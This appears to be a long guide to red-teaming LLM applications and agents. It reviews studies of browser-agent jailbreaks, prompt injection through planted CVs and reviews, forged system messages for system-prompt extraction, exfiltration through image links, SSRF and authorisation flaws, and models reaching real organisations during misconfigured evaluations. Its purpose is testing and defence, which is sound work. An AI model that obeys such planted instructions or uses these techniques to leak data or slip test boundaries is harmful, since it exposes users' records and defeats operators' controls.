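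Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* distinguishes what an agent says it is willing to do from what it does. An agent that offers to include a password file if told where to put it deserves review, but a trace showing that the command read the file is much stronger evidence. The probe should also refer to files that exist in the test project. If they don't exist, the tester learns only what the agent might have done with real ones.

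A failed test can have several causes, so the guide advises testers to work out which component needs fixing. If an agent reads a secret from a neighbouring project's folder that the harness was supposed to block, the company should repair the harness. If the agent was allowed to read the secret but then copied it into a public report, the unsafe behaviour came from the model. A canary left over from an earlier probe indicates a contaminated test, so each probe needs a fresh copy of the project.

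### Chat models and browser agents

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may not refuse it as an agent. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested this with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task has a matching chat request. For instance, a chat request to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number becomes, for the agent, an instruction to write the email to a particular address.

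Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and attempted 74% of the tasks as a browser agent. When people rewrote the prompts to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and an agent using o1-preview attempted 63.

Browser agents read long web pages, so the researchers tested whether long input alone weakened refusals by putting about 25,000 tokens of page text before the chat requests. GPT-4o still complied with fewer than 10% of them, so length doesn't explain the difference. The agent's instructions, its list of possible actions and the changed wording of the tasks could each have contributed, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. GPT-4o was also the judge, and manual checks found that it erred in both directions, though the researchers considered the errors too few to change the main result. The peer-reviewed version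 appeared in 2025 as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.

Models were also less safe inside agents in other comparisons. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them on its own. It also cites a study of coding agents in which putting a model inside an agent multiplied the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.6 on average.

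#### The same benchmark in 2026

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, reused BrowserART to compare a single agent with systems of several agents. They did not test the bare model, so this is not a replication of the chat comparison, but their single GPT-4o agent offers a partial check on the earlier figure. They sorted each run into one of four outcomes:

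- the agent refused while planning (75%);
- it refused after starting (1%);
- it took at least one harmful action without completing the task (14%);
- it completed the harmful task (10%).

Even if the last two outcomes both count as attempts, the total is 24%, far below the 74% that Kumar and colleagues reported for the same model name and the same 100 tasks. The two teams used different judges, and their agent software or the exact version of GPT-4o may also have differed. Neither study shows which difference mattered. The description "GPT-4o as a browser agent" is therefore too vague to identify a target.

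Hagag and colleagues then kept the model and tasks the same and changed how the agents divided the work. In one design, a coordinating agent approved every step of a second agent, and the system completed 3% of the harmful tasks. In another, the coordinator split the work between two specialists, and the system completed 38%. The researchers attribute the difference to each specialist seeing only a small, harmless-looking part of the task, such as filling in a form, and so having less reason to refuse.

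The pattern did not hold in desktop tasks, where harmful completions stayed between 2.3% and 9.1%, but the systems completed at most 2% of the ordinary tasks. The low attack rates probably reflect the systems' limited ability as much as their caution.

The problem persists in newer models. In one set of browser tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against an agent using GPT-5.4 and 97.2% against one using Claude Opus 4.6. The harness made little difference for the two models tested in more than one. The attack success rate for GPT-5.2 was 55.6% in one harness and 56.9% in another, and the rate for Opus 4.6 was 97.2% in both. These rates are for agents only, so they don't show how often the same models would have refused in conversation.

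### "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked the open model GPT-OSS-20B, first alone and then inside a system of six agents. They claim to have found "agentic-only" weaknesses, which appear when the model works as an agent but not when it works alone.

The experiment began with 50 harmful goals chosen at random from HarmBench and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote an attack for each goal and revised it over four iterations. GPT-4o-mini also graded the replies, and only the highest harmfulness score, 10, counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 38 goals, or 39.5%. Nine of the successful prompts used role-play and six appealed to authority.

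The six-agent system analysed sales for an online shop. One agent talked to the user, another managed the report, and four specialists did the analysis with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. The researchers sent the system four ordinary messages and recorded the 29 model calls that followed, which they call actions. They recorded each action's complete input, including earlier messages and tool results. To attack an action, they appended a message to its recorded input and graded the model's next output.

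| Test | Material | Iterations | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38 goals | 4 | 39.5% |
| Old prompts added as user messages | 15 successful prompts | None | 57% |
| Old prompts added as the model's own messages | 15 successful prompts | None | 42% |
| Old prompts added as tool messages | 15 successful prompts | None | 40% |
| New attacks where the context ended with a tool call | 15 goals that had failed on the model alone | 5 per context | 46% |
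| New attacks in other contexts | The same 15 goals | 5 per context | 37% |

#### Reused prompts

Each of the 15 prompts needed to work only once on the bare model to enter the set. The paper does not report how often they would work again on that model, which is the fair baseline for the 57% success rate on the agent. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether the agent's context made the prompts less effective.

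Another of its experiments suggests that the baseline could be well below 100%. The researchers repeated prompts that had succeeded in an agent context, keeping the context exactly the same, and their success fell by 50–80% on average. If prompts are this unreliable in an unchanged context, many of the 15 prompts might also have failed against the bare model on a second attempt.

The variation between contexts is better evidence that context matters, because every context received the same prompts. Success ranged from 13% in one recorded action to 87% in another. Input length, which ranged from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, had no linear relationship with success in the later iterative attacks.

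#### The "agentic-only" claim

The researchers next tried 15 of the 23 goals that had failed on the bare model in all 29 contexts. Many attempts succeeded, but this does not establish that the weaknesses exist only in agents, because the bare model was attacked less persistently. Each goal had four iterations on the bare model, compared with five in each of the 29 contexts, or up to 145 in total. The paper does not report rerunning the attack on the bare model with an equal number of iterations.

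A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose all 38 goals were equally difficult and every iteration had the same independent chance of success, p. Since 23 goals survived four iterations:

`(1 − p)⁴ = 23/38, so p ≈ 11.8%`

`Chance of success within five iterations = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 47%`

Under these assumptions, a new five-iteration attack on the bare model would succeed about as often as the attacks in tool contexts (46%) and more often than those in other contexts (37%), so the agent's context would not have made the attacks more successful.

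The assumptions are too favourable to this explanation. Goals differ in difficulty, and those the first attack failed to achieve were probably harder than average, so a real rerun would probably score below 47%. The agent's context may have had some effect. Measuring it would require attacking the same 15 goals on the bare model 29 more times, with five iterations each.

The paper also reports that tool contexts were 24% more vulnerable. This is the relative difference between 46% and 37%, and the absolute difference is nine percentage points. The ranking of tools is less consistent than it first appears, because the tools with the highest and lowest rates both hand work to another agent. Handing work to the strategic analyst had the highest rate (67%), and running Python code had 51%. The paper describes the tool with the lowest rate (27%) as knowledge retrieval, but its name shows that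 it hands work to the order analyst.

#### Text inserted into recorded contexts

The HarmBench goals were to elicit harmful text, and the grader scored text, so the results don't show that an attacker could make the shop's agents misuse a tool. A real run would have continued after the inserted message, and other agents might have passed the harmful output on, ignored it or blocked it.

Some of the insertions would also be difficult in practice. The researchers added user messages to all 29 contexts, but only the main agent talks to users, so a customer has no obvious way to type a message into a specialist's input. The tool messages are closer to a real indirect injection, but the researchers assumed that the attacker's text had already reached the tool's result.

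The researchers acknowledge the other limits: they tested a single application, a small set of goals and one method of attack. They also ran the model with low reasoning effort, which may have weakened its refusals. The study supports testing a model in the context where it will be used, because the same prompts produced very different results in different contexts. It does not establish that any of the weaknesses exist only in agents.

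### Partial progress towards an attacker's goal

Counting successful attacks scores an agent that ignores an attack the same as one that carries out most of it and then stops. Zhu and Yang's attack program, TrajRed, instead scores how far the agent gets through the attack.

For each malicious goal, the tester writes a reference path of K tool calls that would achieve it. M is the number of calls from the start of that path that the agent makes in order, even if it makes other calls in between. The trajectory progress score is:

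`R = M / K`

Suppose a planted CV tells the staff assistant to find Maria's staff number, look up her leave balance and book all of it. If the assistant makes the first two calls and then stops, the attack scores 2/3 even though it failed. TrajRed trains its attacking model on these scores, so an attack that nearly works can still help improve later ones.

Zhu and Yang tested TrajRed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace applications in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Against an agent using the small model Qwen3-4B, TrajRed achieved an ASR of 41.8% and an average progress score of 46.6%, compared with 34.9% and 41.9% for the best competing method. The averages cover four applications, two of which had only 14 and 16 test cases.

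The progress score can show a difference that the ASR does not. When Gemma-3-12B replaced the original target, the ASR fell to 29.3% but the progress score barely changed, at 45.2%. The new agent went almost as far along the malicious paths but completed fewer of them.

However, the score can count normal work as progress. In one test, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The attacker wants the agent to copy the messages from every channel, and the reference path starts by listing the channels and reading them. An agent that ignored the attack would probably make some of the same calls.

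The results suggest that this happened elsewhere too. In the travel application, three simple attack templates never succeeded, yet each had a progress score of exactly 14.3%. In the workspace application, four unsuccessful templates each scored 2.0%. Identical scores from different attacks suggest a minimum set by the user's own tasks. Zhu and Yang interpret progress without success as evidence of risk, but a tester should first run each task without an attack, score it the same way, and count only progress above that baseline against the agent.

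The progress score can also be too low. In the travel application, one competing method had an ASR of 19.0% but a progress score of 11.9%, so at least some of its successful attacks must have taken a route that did not match the reference path. For the staff assistant, the company should use the ASR to report completed harm and the progress score to find where attacks stop.

Neither number means much for an agent that can't do its job. An agent using the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1%, but it completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. A company that compares agents should therefore report each agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks alongside its ASR.

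### Coverage of tool-call risks

An agent can pass every test in a collection because the collection omits the situations where the agent fails. Chen and colleagues built a program, SafeAudit, to estimate how much a collection leaves out. The users it considers are ordinary people who make vague or ambiguous requests, so the method looks for accidents more than attacks. In one case, a user wanted the agent to reply to an email using the payment link in that email. The agent replied to the correct email but took the link from a different email, and that link may have been malicious.

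SafeAudit first prompts a language model to list realistic sequences of tool calls and the ways each could go wrong. For example, an agent might silently choose between two search results, use outdated information, or fail to check that an action worked. SafeAudit then turns these patterns into complete test cases with different users and circumstances.

To find out which cases are new, the researchers turn the existing collection into rules. For each of its test cases, a language model writes a specific instruction that would have prevented the failure. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together cover the collection, then add them one at a time to the agent's instructions and rerun the new cases. A case that becomes safe drops out. The measure is:

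`Uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules / all generated cases`

If 60 of 500 new cases are still unsafe after the last rule, the uncovered rate is 12%. These cases count as uncovered because no lesson from the old collection prevented the failure.

Chen and colleagues applied this to three collections and 12 simulated environments, and reported an uncovered rate of more than 20% in their summary. Individual results varied widely. The rate reached 78.0% in one environment with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. For the AgentHarm collection, every result was below 20%, and for GPT-5 the rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%.

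The rate also depends on the agent and the judge. In the email environment, it was 9.8% for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B. The collection was the same for both, so the difference must come from the agents, which vary in how safely they behave and how well they apply written rules to new situations. A high rate could be due to gaps in the collection, an agent that ignores its instructions, or both. Switching to a different judge lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate in the email environment from 56.4% to 45.8%.

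The method is still useful for comparing collections on one agent. The company could write rules from its existing tests of the staff assistant, generate new requests and examine whatever remains unsafe. It might find, for example, that no test covers a manager who asks to approve leave for "Alex" when two employees have that name.

### The test environment

An agent's score depends on what it can reach during the test, so the target definition should describe the environment as well as the agent. It should state whether the tools are simulated or live, which accounts the agent uses, how the tester isolates the network, and who has given permission.

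#### Simulated and live tools

Simulated tools are safer and easier to reset, but they are usually simpler than real ones. Kumar and colleagues built 40 imitation websites for 77 of their 100 browser tasks, so that the agents could not post harmful material on real social networks. The copies had only the features each task needed, and the researchers warn that agents may face more complicated pages in practice.

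The other 23 tasks needed access to the real internet. For these, Kumar and colleagues started the agents from a search page or from sites without real users, and team members watched each run so they could stop the agent before it did irreversible harm. They also obtained consent before using another research group's test pages. Such supervision slows an automated test considerably, which is a good reason to keep live tasks to a minimum.

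The choice of environment can also change which model looks safest. *DoomArena* found that GPT-4o was the most vulnerable model on online forum tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable on shopping tasks.

#### Accounts and network isolation

Test accounts should have the same permissions as real ones but contain invented data, and their passwords and keys should not work anywhere else. If the agent reveals a credential during a test, the tester learns of the weakness, and nobody can use the credential to get into other systems.

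Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes how much the infrastructure around a model can matter. It tested an agent using a model whose refusals had been removed, so that they could not hide weaknesses elsewhere. In the least protected version, the agent's tools ran in the same place as 22 sensitive settings, including access keys, and probes for those settings succeeded half the time. The next version moved the tools to a separate container and blocked almost all outgoing traffic. The account covers a single agent and comes from a vendor, so the success rates deserve little weight, but using a model without refusals is a good way to test the harness separately from the model.

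Blocking the network protects outsiders, but it can hide an attack that would have succeeded. If an agent tries to send Maria's file to an outside address and the connection fails, a grader that checks only for received data will record a failed attack. Promptfoo recommends using a trap address that the agent can contact. Its server records the request, and the data stays under the tester's control.

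In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A tester therefore can't rely on the intended configuration or on instructing the agent to stay inside the test environment. The network has to enforce the limit, and someone has to check that it does before the first probe.

#### Permission from third parties

A company can authorise attacks on its own systems, but an agent may reach systems that belong to someone else. The staff assistant's booking tool might run on a supplier's servers, and a planted instruction might direct the agent to a public website or a real person's email address. Without the supplier's permission, the company has to test with a copy of the booking service.

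For the staff assistant, the environment part of the definition could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Test copies of document search and leave booking, with the real permission checks | An ordinary employee's account can't book leave for a colleague |
| Accounts and data | Invented employees, with keys that work only in the test | The same keys fail on the live system |
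| Network | No outgoing connections except to the model's provider and a trap address | A harmless request to an outside website fails |
| Third parties | Written permission from the model's provider, and no live service from the booking supplier | The agent's configuration contains none of the supplier's live addresses |
| Evidence | The trace, the booking database before and after each probe, and the trap server's log | A harmless booking appears in both the trace and the database |
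| Emergency stop | A named person who can shut down the agent and cancel its keys | That person stops a harmless run successfully |

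## Web applications as targets

The fourth version of the staff assistant runs on a web page with a login. If the tester defines the target as the whole application, it also includes the browser, the user accounts and the ordinary code that connects them to the model. Many weaknesses in such code are older than language models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of research on web security, argues that language models spread and amplify these weaknesses between browser and server.

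### From login to rendered page

Suppose Priya logs in and asks how much leave she has left. Her browser sends the question to the application server with a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. The server matches the session to Priya and runs the question through an input filter. The model then calls the leave tool, which queries the database and returns a balance. The model writes a reply, an output filter scans it, and the page turns it into formatted text.

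| Layer | What it adds to the target | What a tester misses by calling the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Stores the cookie and attaches it to requests | Requests that a malicious page sends in the user's name |
| Login | Links each request to an account and a role | Sessions that the server assigns to the wrong person |
| Application server | Builds the model's input and stores conversations | Tampering with the request, and replies that reach the wrong user |
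| Input filter | Blocks some messages before they reach the model | Attacks that the filter stops, and harmless questions that it blocks by mistake |
| Model with retrieval and tools | Turns text into searches, queries and bookings | The effects of those actions, and any permission checks on them |
| Output filter | Blocks or edits some replies | Leaks that the filter catches |
| Page rendering | Turns the reply into text, links and images | Scripts that run and images that load |

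### Other people's records and forbidden functions

An application has broken object-level authorisation if it doesn't check whether a user may access a particular record. Promptfoo calls this the most common and most damaging weakness in APIs. In the staff assistant, the leave tool takes a staff number. If Priya gets the model to enter Maria's number and the tool doesn't check it against Priya's session, she sees Maria's leave balance. The fault is in the leave tool or the service behind it.

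Broken function-level authorisation is the equivalent flaw for operations. Priya might get the assistant to approve her own leave, although only managers may approve leave. The fault is in the code that runs the approval without checking her role.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public report of the first flaw. A chatbot took order numbers from customers' messages and passed them to a lookup function, which did not check who owned the order. The numbers followed a predictable pattern and the chatbot had no rate limit, so an outsider could try them one after another in plain requests and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses.

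The lookup function would still be flawed even if the model refused such requests. Refusals vary with the wording of the request and from run to run. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for a colleague's record. If the attempts are independent, an employee who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting the record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A permission check in ordinary code returns the same result every time. It can also use the session to identify the user, whereas the model may have to rely on what the user says. If an attacker can reach the lookup function without going through the chatbot, the model's refusals offer no protection.

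Automated probes can blur the distinction between a model's refusal and a permission check in the application. Promptfoo's *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin* focuses on whether the model refuses requests for other people's data and avoids changing their records. If the model refuses every probe, the application passes even when it has no permission check. Promptfoo's *Broken Function Level Authorization (BFLA) Plugin* warns instead that a model may run the wrong operation while sounding cooperative. NVISO combined both sets of probes with a third for role-based access, aiming to cover all of its chatbot's access control. Probes that go through the model can't provide complete coverage, because they test the code behind the model only when the model makes the forbidden call.

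The company should therefore also test the check without the model. The tester logs in as Priya, sends Maria's staff number straight to the leave service, and expects the service to reject it.

### Database queries and internal addresses

In SQL injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a command to a database. The usual defence is a prepared statement, in which the developer writes the command in advance and the user supplies only values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that prepared statements are not enough when a model writes the command. They cite an earlier experiment with a chatbot whose database account could read every table and run any command, so an outsider could obtain the user table by asking for it in plain language.

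The fault was in the code that ran the model's harmful query with unlimited rights. A database account with read-only access to approved tables limits the damage, whatever query the model writes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes SQL injection only where a model writes the query or where untrusted database content enters its prompt. That scope is sensible for a survey, but a company testing its whole application also needs to look for ordinary SQL injection that doesn't involve the model.

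In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes the server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page on the internal network. The fault is in the component that fetches any address it receives, and often also in the internal service that accepts every request from its own network.

#### Seven models in one application

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery (SSRF) in TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they built for the purpose. Its only tool could fetch any address, and the machine it ran on also hosted an administration service that required no login. The attacker could use the chat and post reviews but could not reach that service directly. In April 2026, the researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models. The table gives the number of successes.

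| Model | Probe an internal port | Read user records | Change or delete data | Change data, with an empty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application had the same flaw in every row. A tester who saw only the results for GPT-5.2 could have concluded that TicketOracle was secure, and the company could then have exposed its user records by switching to a cheaper model. GPT-oss 120B never revealed the records but changed or deleted data in all ten trials, so a model's refusal of one forbidden action is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

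The zeros are weak evidence of safety. The researchers did not refine their prompts against the newer models, and the ten trials took place in one conversation, so earlier refusals could influence later ones. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the prompt repeated. The scoring could also miss harm. In every column but the last, a trial counted as a success only if the model made the request and reported the result, so an unreported deletion would have counted as a failure. For the last column, the researchers checked the server's log.

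They also tried a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack. They then planted a review claiming that the list now included an internal address. With the original prompt, planted reviews had succeeded 6 times out of 10 against Llama 3.3 and 5 times out of 10 against GPT-oss. With the stricter prompt, they succeeded all 10 times against Llama and never against GPT-oss. The planted text in the second test contained extra wording aimed at the list, so the stricter prompt may not explain the rise for Llama.

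The list used to catch forbidden addresses was part of the model's instructions, so the model still had to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches these addresses before the model can reason about them. They later make a sounder recommendation, that the application itself should build each address from a validated event number and reject internal destinations.

#### An outdated component

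Attackers can sometimes compromise an AI application without exploiting its model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a server-side request forgery (SSRF) weakness in an application that used generative AI to process video. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. Microsoft's team scanned the application's services, crafted a malicious file, uploaded it, and checked the responses for details of internal resources.

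The fault was in FFmpeg, so no change to the model's training or instructions would have removed it. The product team installed a secure version and moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access, which also limits the harm from any similar flaw in future. A red team that sent only text prompts would have missed the problem. This single case, from a review of more than 100 products, doesn't show how common such flaws are.

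Security advisories suggest that conventional flaws are widespread in software built around language models. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned such models or related tools. They found no new type of coding error specific to language models. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 occurrences. Cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's script, occurred 19 times, and SQL injection occurred 11 times.

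The finding partly reflects the classification scheme, which describes errors in code and has no field for a model's involvement. When the researchers classified 100 of the advisories by risks specific to language-model applications, they assigned 18% to prompt injection and 20% to excessive agency. The advisories cover open-source packages, so they don't measure how often deployed applications contain these flaws.

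### Leaks between sessions and through the page

A cross-session leak gives one user information from another user's session. Suppose the server saves replies to common questions to reduce costs, and looks them up by the question's wording alone. Maria asks how much leave she has left. When Priya types the same question, the server sends her Maria's answer. The fault is in the server's cache, and the model can't refuse because the server never calls it for the second question.

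Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* lists cross-session leaks as a risk for RAG systems, agents and chatbots. To find the caching error, the tester has to ask the same question from two accounts with different leave balances. Two sessions under one account would return the same balance with or without the error.

A forged request can also contaminate a session. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request to another site, and the browser automatically attaches the user's cookie. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a hypothetical case, which they did not test, where such a request could write a false payment address into an assistant's memory, and the model would retrieve it in a later conversation. The fault would be in the server, for accepting the request without verifying that it came from the application's own page.

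Data can also leave through the reply. A planted instruction might make the model include an image whose web address contains Maria's salary. When the page displays the reply, the browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address. Priya doesn't have to click anything, as she would with a link carrying the same data. The model supplied the address, but the fault is in page code that loads images from any website. Limiting images to approved sites prevents this leak even when the model follows the planted instruction.

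Cross-site scripting is more serious because the page runs part of the reply as code. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on DeepSeek's chat page in 2024, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian. His prompt got the model to decode a disguised script, and the page ran the result, which could read the user's login token. The page should have displayed the script as text. Training the model never to write scripts would be a poor fix, because users have good reasons to ask for them.

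### HTTP requests or a browser

A tester can send probes through the HTTP API or type them into the page with an automated browser. A browser test shows whether an image loads or a script runs. With the API, the tester can flag a suspicious address in the text of the reply but doesn't see what the page would do with that text.

Over HTTP, the tester can change parts of the request that the page hides from users. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that website owners install. Eight of them sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each message and did not verify it on arrival, so an attacker could insert messages that the chatbot had never written. In seven of the eight, the attacker could also add false system messages, which models treat as instructions from the developer. A tester who only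 typed into the chat box would not find this flaw.

Browser tests are slower and break more easily. When Kaya and colleagues tried to check automatically which websites had working chatbots, the chatbot plugins had no stable interface. Page structure, loading methods and consent prompts differed between sites and versions, and sometimes within a single plugin. They limited the automated check to three popular plugins and also inspected 200 randomly chosen sites by hand. On 37 of the 162 sites with a visible chatbot, the chatbot didn't work, often because the owner had run out of credit with the model's provider.

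Some of this variation affects HTTP tests too, because the plugins also used different network protocols. A company testing its own application has an easier task because it controls both the page and the API and can update its tests when either changes.

### Two studies of deployed applications

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe an early test of commercial products. They first tried existing prompt injections on ten applications, with little success. They then built an attack program called HouYi, which sent sample questions to each application to infer its purpose. Each attack prompt combined an ordinary request, a passage meant to separate that request from what followed, and the attacker's own request. A language model evaluated each response, and HouYi revised the prompt if the attack failed.

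The researchers extracted each application's API by hand so HouYi could connect to it. They tested 36 applications with up to five goals, such as revealing the system prompt or writing unrelated code, and made five attempts at each. HouYi succeeded at least once against 31 of 36 (86.1%), and ten vendors confirmed the findings.

The count covers applications that an attacker could divert from their purpose, which is easier than stealing data. Some targets were general chatbots, whose purpose may include writing code on request. Liu and colleagues made a similar objection to the chatbot results in their own pilot. The models behind these applications are also long out of date, so the 86.1% figure is only of historical interest.

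More recently, Kaya and colleagues studied 17 chatbot plugins, which appeared on 10,417 websites in August 2024. On 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin, a plain request for the chatbot's system prompt worked 1% of the time. Forging a system message in the conversation history raised this to 56%, and forging a message from the chatbot raised it to 55%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%) appeared to reveal their instructions. The researchers did not have the real instructions and judged by the style of the replies, so some of the 219 sets of instructions may have been invented.

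They also looked for indirect entry points on 100 online shops with working chatbots from the same plugin. On 13 of these sites, the chatbot repeated details from customer reviews, so an attacker who posted a review could probably get text into the model's input. The researchers planted nothing on the live sites. The plugin's developer fixed the forged-history flaw after the researchers reported it.

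The two success rates are not comparable because HouYi worked through ordinary user input, while the forged messages exploited a missing check on the server. Kaya and colleagues also left out the larger commercial platforms. Neither study tested whether one user could open another's records, so the results don't show how common authorisation flaws are.

### When a filter stops the probe

If the staff assistant's input filter blocks a probe, the application has passed, but the model has not been tested. A grader that records only "attack failed" loses this information. The tester can keep it by recording where each probe stopped.

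| What happened | Application | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocked the message | Passed | Not tested |
| The model refused | Passed | Passed |
| The model revealed a salary, and the output filter blocked the reply | Passed | Failed |
| The model made a forbidden tool call, and the permission check rejected it | Passed | Failed |
| A salary reached the wrong employee through the model's reply | Failed | Failed |
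| The cache sent one employee's answer to another | Failed | Not tested |

An output filter can only block text. If the model has already booked leave in a colleague's name, blocking the reply doesn't undo the booking, so the application has still failed.

Parts of an application can block attacks even if nobody designed them as filters. In their pilot, Liu and colleagues found that a tool for generating web pages accepted only certain output formats. An attack that otherwise failed could succeed once they added an instruction about the format. The model was already open to manipulation, but the application had not displayed the result. Time limits and badly handled errors also stopped attacks.

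To measure the input filter's effect separately from the model's, the company can run the same probes with the filter on and then off. Suppose it sends the staff assistant 200 probes that try to obtain a colleague's salary. With the filter on, the filter blocks 160 probes and the model reveals a salary in response to 8 of the other 40, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 4% (8/200). With the filter off, the model reveals a salary in response to 90 of the 200, so the ASR is 45%.

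The 4% estimates how often these probes would succeed against the application employees use, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the application. The 45% shows how much protection remains when the filter misses an attack, which helps the company choose a model and judge how much it depends on the filter. The 20% success rate among the probes that got through (8/40) measures neither of these, because the filter determined which probes reached the model.

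The 4% is probably too low for a determined employee, who would reword a blocked message and try again, so the company should let the attacking program revise its probes with the filter on. It should also send ordinary questions about leave, because a filter that blocks everything would score 0%. If the filter belongs to the model's provider, the company may be unable to switch it off. It can then report blocked probes separately, but it can't tell how the model would have answered them.

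Both runs show that the model can retrieve salary data that the person asking isn't allowed to see. The permission check on the personnel files is faulty, and the company should fix it before adjusting the filter.

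## Choosing probes to fit the target

A probe family is relevant to a target if the target has an entry point the attacker can use, something worth protecting, and a path from one to the other.

The planted CV meets this test in the second version of the staff assistant. The applicant can get text into the personnel documents, the company wants its managers to have an accurate picture of applicants, and the document search connects the two. The first version has no document search, so the tester can leave out this family of probes. The tester could also leave out document extraction probes if the second version searched only the staff handbook, because every employee may read it and there would be no confidential asset to extract.

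A tester should leave out a family of probes only when the target lacks the component those probes need, not when someone believes the component is safe. A path still exists when a defence guards it. The permission filter should keep Maria's file away from her colleagues, and the company runs the test to find out whether it does. If the tester has replaced a component with a dummy, the path still exists in the live system, and the results should list it as untested.

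The rule has to be read more loosely for failures that nobody intends. Suppose an employee asks an honest question about parental leave and the system invents a policy in reply. The entry point is then an ordinary question rather than an attack, and the asset is the employee's correct understanding of the real policy.

### Questions about the target

A tester can apply the rule by answering six questions, mostly from the target definition.

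| Question | Probe families to add if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the target search documents? | Document extraction, corpus poisoning, invented sources |
| Can it call tools? | Forbidden operations; also server-side request forgery if a tool fetches web addresses, and SQL injection if text from the user or model can become part of a database command |
| Does it keep memory between conversations? | Memory poisoning |
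| Do its users have different roles or different records? | Access to other people's data, leaks between sessions |
| Does it read content that outsiders can write? | Indirect prompt injection |
| Does a page or program display or run its output? | Scripts in replies, data leaks through images and links |

If every answer is no, the tester can still use the probe families that need only a model and a message, such as those for harmful content, bias and invented facts.

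Some answers depend on the attacker. If only HR staff can add personnel documents and they never file anything from outside, a job applicant can't attack through those documents, but a dishonest HR employee can. When nobody can answer a question, the tester should assume the answer is yes until someone has checked the code. Asking the target is a weaker check because a model can describe its own tools wrongly.

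Even if the answer is yes, the chosen tool may not be able to run the test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT does not natively run agents, call tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. A team using PyRIT to test the third version of the assistant would need its own code to check the booking database.

### Promptfoo's exclusion table

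Promptfoo's catalogue held 157 plugins in June 2026. They fall into six categories: brand, compliance and legal, datasets, security and access control, trust and safety, and custom tests. To help testers narrow the choice, Promptfoo lists the tests that do not apply to certain designs.

| Design | Tests that do not apply, according to Promptfoo |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Security and access control |
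| Single user role | Access control |
| Prompt and response | Resource fetching and injection attacks |

Whether the target is a bare model or an application is a reasonable first filter for choosing probes. A bare model has no database, so a SQL injection probe can at most get it to write a harmful command that nothing will run. Promptfoo's examples of plugins to skip for a foundation model are SQL injection, server-side request forgery and broken object-level authorisation, all of which need an application.

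The first row goes much further than those examples because it excludes a category of nearly 60 plugins, several of which test the model itself.

| Plugin in the excluded category | How a bare model can fail |
|---|---|
| Divergent repetition | A repetitive prompt makes it reproduce text from its training data |
| Special token injection | It treats a user's imitation of the chat template's markers as real ones |
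| Model identification | It reveals its version or its maker |
| Reasoning DoS | A prompt makes it produce far more intermediate text than the question needs |
| Malicious code | It writes the code, which requires no tools |

The category even includes a test of whether a system recognises dangerous drug interactions, which depends mostly on medical knowledge. Promptfoo lists RAG document exfiltration under compliance and legal. A tester who followed the first row literally would skip the test for memorised training data but could still ask a bare model for the contents of documents it has never had.

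A second table in Promptfoo's guide to vulnerability types has columns for RAG systems, agents and chatbots, and marks all five of the plugins above as relevant to all three. This seems inconsistent with excluding the same plugins for a foundation model, since a chatbot can be little more than a model with written instructions. The second table is also too inclusive, because it marks RAG poisoning as relevant to chatbots. Only chatbots that search documents have a document collection to poison, and those are RAG systems, which have their own column.

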